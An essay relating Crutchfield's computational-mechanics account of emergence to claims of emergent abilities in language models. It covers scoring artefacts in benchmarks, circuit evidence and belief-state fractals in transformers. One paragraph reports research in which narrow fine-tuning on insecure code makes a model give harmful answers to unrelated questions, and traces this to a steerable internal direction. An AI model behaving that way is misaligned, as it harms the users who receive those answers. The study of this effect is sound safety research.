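### The dispute over the edge of chaos

Around 1990, Christopher Langton, Norman Packard and Stuart Kauffman linked computation, adaptation and life to the "edge of chaos", the boundary between orderly and chaotic behavior. Crutchfield plotted statistical complexity against randomness for 193 settings of the logistic map and 303 of the circle map. In both graphs complexity was highest near the boundary, which might seem to support them. Grassberger says the single clear peak in an earlier version of the logistic graph came from using sequences of one fixed length, and that a more careful calculation of a similar quantity shows a much richer structure.

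Crutchfield rejects the general rule. Storing information requires some stability and producing it requires some instability, but he sees no general reason why a system must be at the boundary to do both. Natural language, for example, has to be unpredictable enough to be informative, so it lies well away from the boundary, where the entropy rate is zero. He also objects that the three proposals use words such as "order", "complexity" and "computation" without grounding them in the kind of computation a system performs.

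Crutchfield's main counterexample is the hidden Markov process, which is highly chaotic and yet needs a counter with unlimited memory. It is not an ideal choice, since by his own account the instrument causes that complexity. Another construction in the paper, a 16-state machine with random transition probabilities close to 1/2, avoids this problem. Its output is very unpredictable and far from any boundary with order, yet an observer typically needs about 4 bits of memory to predict it as well as possible.

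## Judging claims of emergent capabilities in AI

Researchers who study large language models also speak of emergence, usually in a different sense from Crutchfield's. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This definition covers model size and unpredictability but not how a model produces its answers. The paper had more than 5,500 citations, according to the survey *Emergence* (2025).

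### Jumps in benchmark scores

A well-known example is three-digit addition. In a 2022 study by Deep Ganguli and colleagues (cited in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025), a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how testers score answers. For example, a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If every answer has three digits and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability, the chance of a fully correct answer is the cube of that probability.

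| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Accuracy per digit roughly doubles at each step, but the first step doubles the size of the model and the next multiplies it by thirteen, so this measure shows no sudden improvement at the largest size. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit by counting the wrong tokens in each answer, the curves became smoother. They also found that small models scored above chance once the test had enough questions to detect it.

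Berti and colleagues doubt that this explains every case. If a model answers 2724 when asked to add 4237 and 5487, it gets only one token wrong, but the correct sum is 9724, so it is off by 7,000. Partial credit may therefore reward answers that merely look right. On some tasks, including translation between French and English, scores jumped even with partial credit.

A 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues, described in the survey, may explain part of the disagreement. They trained 200 to 250 networks of each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned the task and those that had failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. An experimenter who trains only one network per size may therefore see a sharp jump or a gentle slope by chance.

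### How the 1994 paper reaches this debate

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct link between the 1994 paper and emergent abilities in AI. It lists the sudden abilities of language models among the puzzles that a theory of emergence should explain, cites the 1994 paper and reviews the theory of causal states. But it says that Crutchfield and his colleagues provided neither a clear definition of emergence nor a quantitative theory of it. The 1994 paper does contain an operational definition, which requires a gain in computing power. Yuan and colleagues are right that this definition yields no number, since it relies on a ranking of machines.

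They instead review measures such as effective information, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues use. An investigator sets a system to each of its states equally often and calculates how many bits of information the present state gives about the next. For example, if three of a system's four states each lead at random to any of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself, the effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging the three into one leaves two states, each leading only to itself, and raises the effective information to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. Like Rosas and colleagues' closure tests, the measure compares two descriptions of the same process, so it does not show whether the process has acquired a new ability.

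Other authors use ideas that descend from Crutchfield's without citing the 1994 paper. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a 2024 review that Crutchfield co-wrote and Shalizi and Moore's paper on macrostates. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) builds on later work in computational mechanics, the field that grew out of the epsilon-machine. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also uses epsilon-machines. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) does cite the 1994 paper, but for the geometry of belief states, not for emergence. Sloot and colleagues connect the 1994 paper to research on transformers by citing Shai and colleagues in their introduction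 to the Santa Fe Institute's 2024 reprint.

Neither Berti and colleagues nor Havlík, in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), cite Crutchfield. Havlík argues that the abilities are emergent because nobody can deduce them from the behavior of single artificial neurons. This is close to the loosest of Crutchfield's three senses of emergence, although Havlík also wants a definition based on what happens to information inside the network. None of these works applies Crutchfield's operational definition to a jump in test scores.

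### Applying the distinction to addition

This application also extends Crutchfield's ideas beyond his own use of them. In his terms, the tester is an outside observer, and the benchmark with its scoring rule is the instrument. On the same network, whole-answer scoring shows a jump and digit scoring does not. Even a jump that appeared under every scoring rule would establish only pattern formation, because it would not show what had changed inside the network.

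The operational definition compares one process before and after a change, whereas the models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters are separate networks. An investigator could treat size as a setting to vary, as Crutchfield did with the parameter of the logistic map, but saved copies from a single training run would fit the definition more closely. Du and colleagues (2024) followed three models through training in this way. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the model's general error in predicting text fell below a threshold, then rose abruptly. This happened even when the metric measured the model's confidence in the right answer.

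The change must also bring a more powerful kind of computation. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a finite table could hold every sum, and a perfect score would not show what class of machine produced it. A network that had learned to add column by column and carry could handle numbers of any length. No finite automaton can do this if the two numbers come one after the other, because it would have to store the whole first number while reading the second. A real network, like every physical computer, has limited memory and is therefore finite, so it is more useful to ask whether a description of its method has to grow as the numbers get longer or whether one short procedure covers them all.

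Some part of the network must also use the new structure. If the network stores a carried 1, a researcher should be able to find it and change it to 0, and the next digit of the answer should change by one. If the answer stays the same, the researcher has found a pattern that the network doesn't use.

### Evidence from inside the networks

Krakauer and colleagues also ask for more than a jump in performance. They would reserve "emergence" for cases in which a network succeeds at a task and has formed new coarse-grained representations that account for the success. These representations are a few internal variables that explain the network's behavior without reference to its individual weights, much as pressure and total mass help engineers predict how a fluid will flow without following its molecules. They ask for this evidence because language models, like brains, absorb structure from complex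 surroundings, so good performance may only mean that training has put an ability in place piece by piece.

They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Scaling: adding parts produces a new organization that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the organization changes rapidly, as in a phase transition.
- Compression: the system exploits its own compressed representations.
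- Novel bases: the system finds a new internal alphabet for encoding regularities.
- Generalization: abilities from one task help with different ones.

The compression condition comes closest to intrinsic emergence, because it requires the system to use what it has formed. But a system can qualify without meeting it, and none of the five conditions involves a more powerful class of machine. Krakauer and colleagues are stricter than Crutchfield about training, since they would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it in. Crutchfield's definition requires only that the capability was absent before, and the agents in his imagined world learn from experience.

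In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues expressed doubts about how general and intelligent language models were at the time. Their criterion doesn't depend on those doubts, because test scores alone don't reveal a model's mechanism, however capable the model is.

Berti and colleagues adopt the criterion and ask whether a simple internal circuit tracks an ability, whether altering the circuit changes the behavior, and whether the circuit explains the behavior without reference to the individual weights. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested this way. For arithmetic, the survey describes a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that language models work through multi-digit problems digit by digit and appear to store partial results in their internal activity. The addition example calls for this kind of structure. However, the models had trouble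 with longer sequences, where a general procedure should still work.

Yang and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, provide a stronger case. They studied how models with 2 to 72 billion parameters find abstract rules, such as the pattern shared by "cat dog cat" and "red blue red." Early components convert the tokens into abstract variables, middle components predict which variable comes next, and late components convert that variable back into a token. The evidence includes experiments that altered or disabled these components. Four older GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust versions of the early components and did badly at finding rules. So later parts of the larger networks use a pattern that earlier parts produce, which is what intrinsic emergence requires. But the newer models are different systems from GPT-2 and were trained differently, and the comparison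 does not show that they belong to a higher class of machine.

A system can also use a new pattern without gaining computational power. A language model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) traced this change to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Adding activity in that direction to a well-behaved model made up to half of its answers harmful. Removing it from models trained on other bad examples cut their harmful behavior by 78 to 90 percent. The direction is a pattern the model uses, but it changes how the model behaves rather than what kind of computation it can perform.

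### Belief states inside a transformer

The most detailed evidence that networks form the structures in Crutchfield's theory comes from much smaller systems. Shai and colleagues used a hidden Markov model with three states, each of which has its own token, A, B or C. At every step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits a token, which in 85 percent of cases is the one belonging to its new state. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can update a belief state with Bayes' rule:

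b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, and P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process goes from i to j and emits token x. P(x) is the probability of that token under the old belief. The first few updates give these values:

| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
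| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Each row is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token from up to ten earlier ones. It had four layers and represented each position with 64 numbers, which each layer uses and adds to. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in this 64-dimensional space that matched the calculated belief states, and found the fractal there.

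Shai and colleagues checked whether the regression had produced the fractal by accident, which might happen with 64 numbers to combine. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle. The fractal also formed gradually during training, so the network's design alone did not produce it.

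Another of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones, and the network represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The information was spread across several layers, with none holding all of it.

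Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the network uses these representations to update beliefs. Their regression shows only that an outside observer can extract the information from the network.

Piotrowski and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer computes the fractal for variants of the three-state process. Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, assigns each token an arrow toward its own corner of the triangle and adds the arrows. A token's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with each step back, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. When x is 0.15, the weight falls to 55 percent after one step and about 30 percent after two. The sums form a fractal, but not the correct one, because attention adds each token's contribution separately, whereas under Bayes' rule the effect of a token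 depends on all the others. A later stage, which processes each position separately, transforms this fractal into the correct one.

The same analysis predicts that a single attention unit will fail when x is greater than 1/3. The factor is then negative, so a token's influence has to alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights cannot be negative. A network with one attention unit represented the belief states incompletely and made worse predictions. With two units, one supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and the network represented the belief states completely.

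One part of this network builds a pattern, another part works on it, and predictions get worse when the pattern is incomplete, which is good evidence that the system itself uses the pattern. A more direct test would alter the belief state in a running network and check whether its predictions change to match. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports interventions on a model of ordinary text, for which nobody can calculate the correct belief states. Only one group of internal features passed both the predictive and the causal test, and the results are preliminary.

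### The missing test of a new model class

None of these experiments tests innovation, the move to a new model class. The researchers chose a hidden Markov model, calculated its belief states and looked for them in the network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), on interacting agents, describes the same approach. The gradual appearance of the fractal shows that training made the network a better predictor, but not that the network moved to a new model class. The three-state process has infinitely many belief states, which Crutchfield treats as a signal to look for a higher class. But a network limited to ten tokens can receive fewer than 90,000 different sequences, so a finite approximation is enough.

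Shai and colleagues treat the choice of model class as a matter of representation. They point out that strings of matched parentheses, usually attributed to a machine with a stack, could also come from a hidden Markov model with an infinite chain of states. The difference is crucial for Crutchfield because only the machine with a stack is a finite description.

Researchers could test for innovation by training a network on parentheses nested to a limited depth, then checking whether it has a separate internal state for each depth or a single mechanism that also works beyond that depth. Copies of the network saved during training would show whether one had replaced the other, and disabling the mechanism would show whether the network relied on it. The theory does not settle the outcome in advance, because computational mechanics does not predict how a network will generalize to sequences outside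 its training data (*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, 2026).
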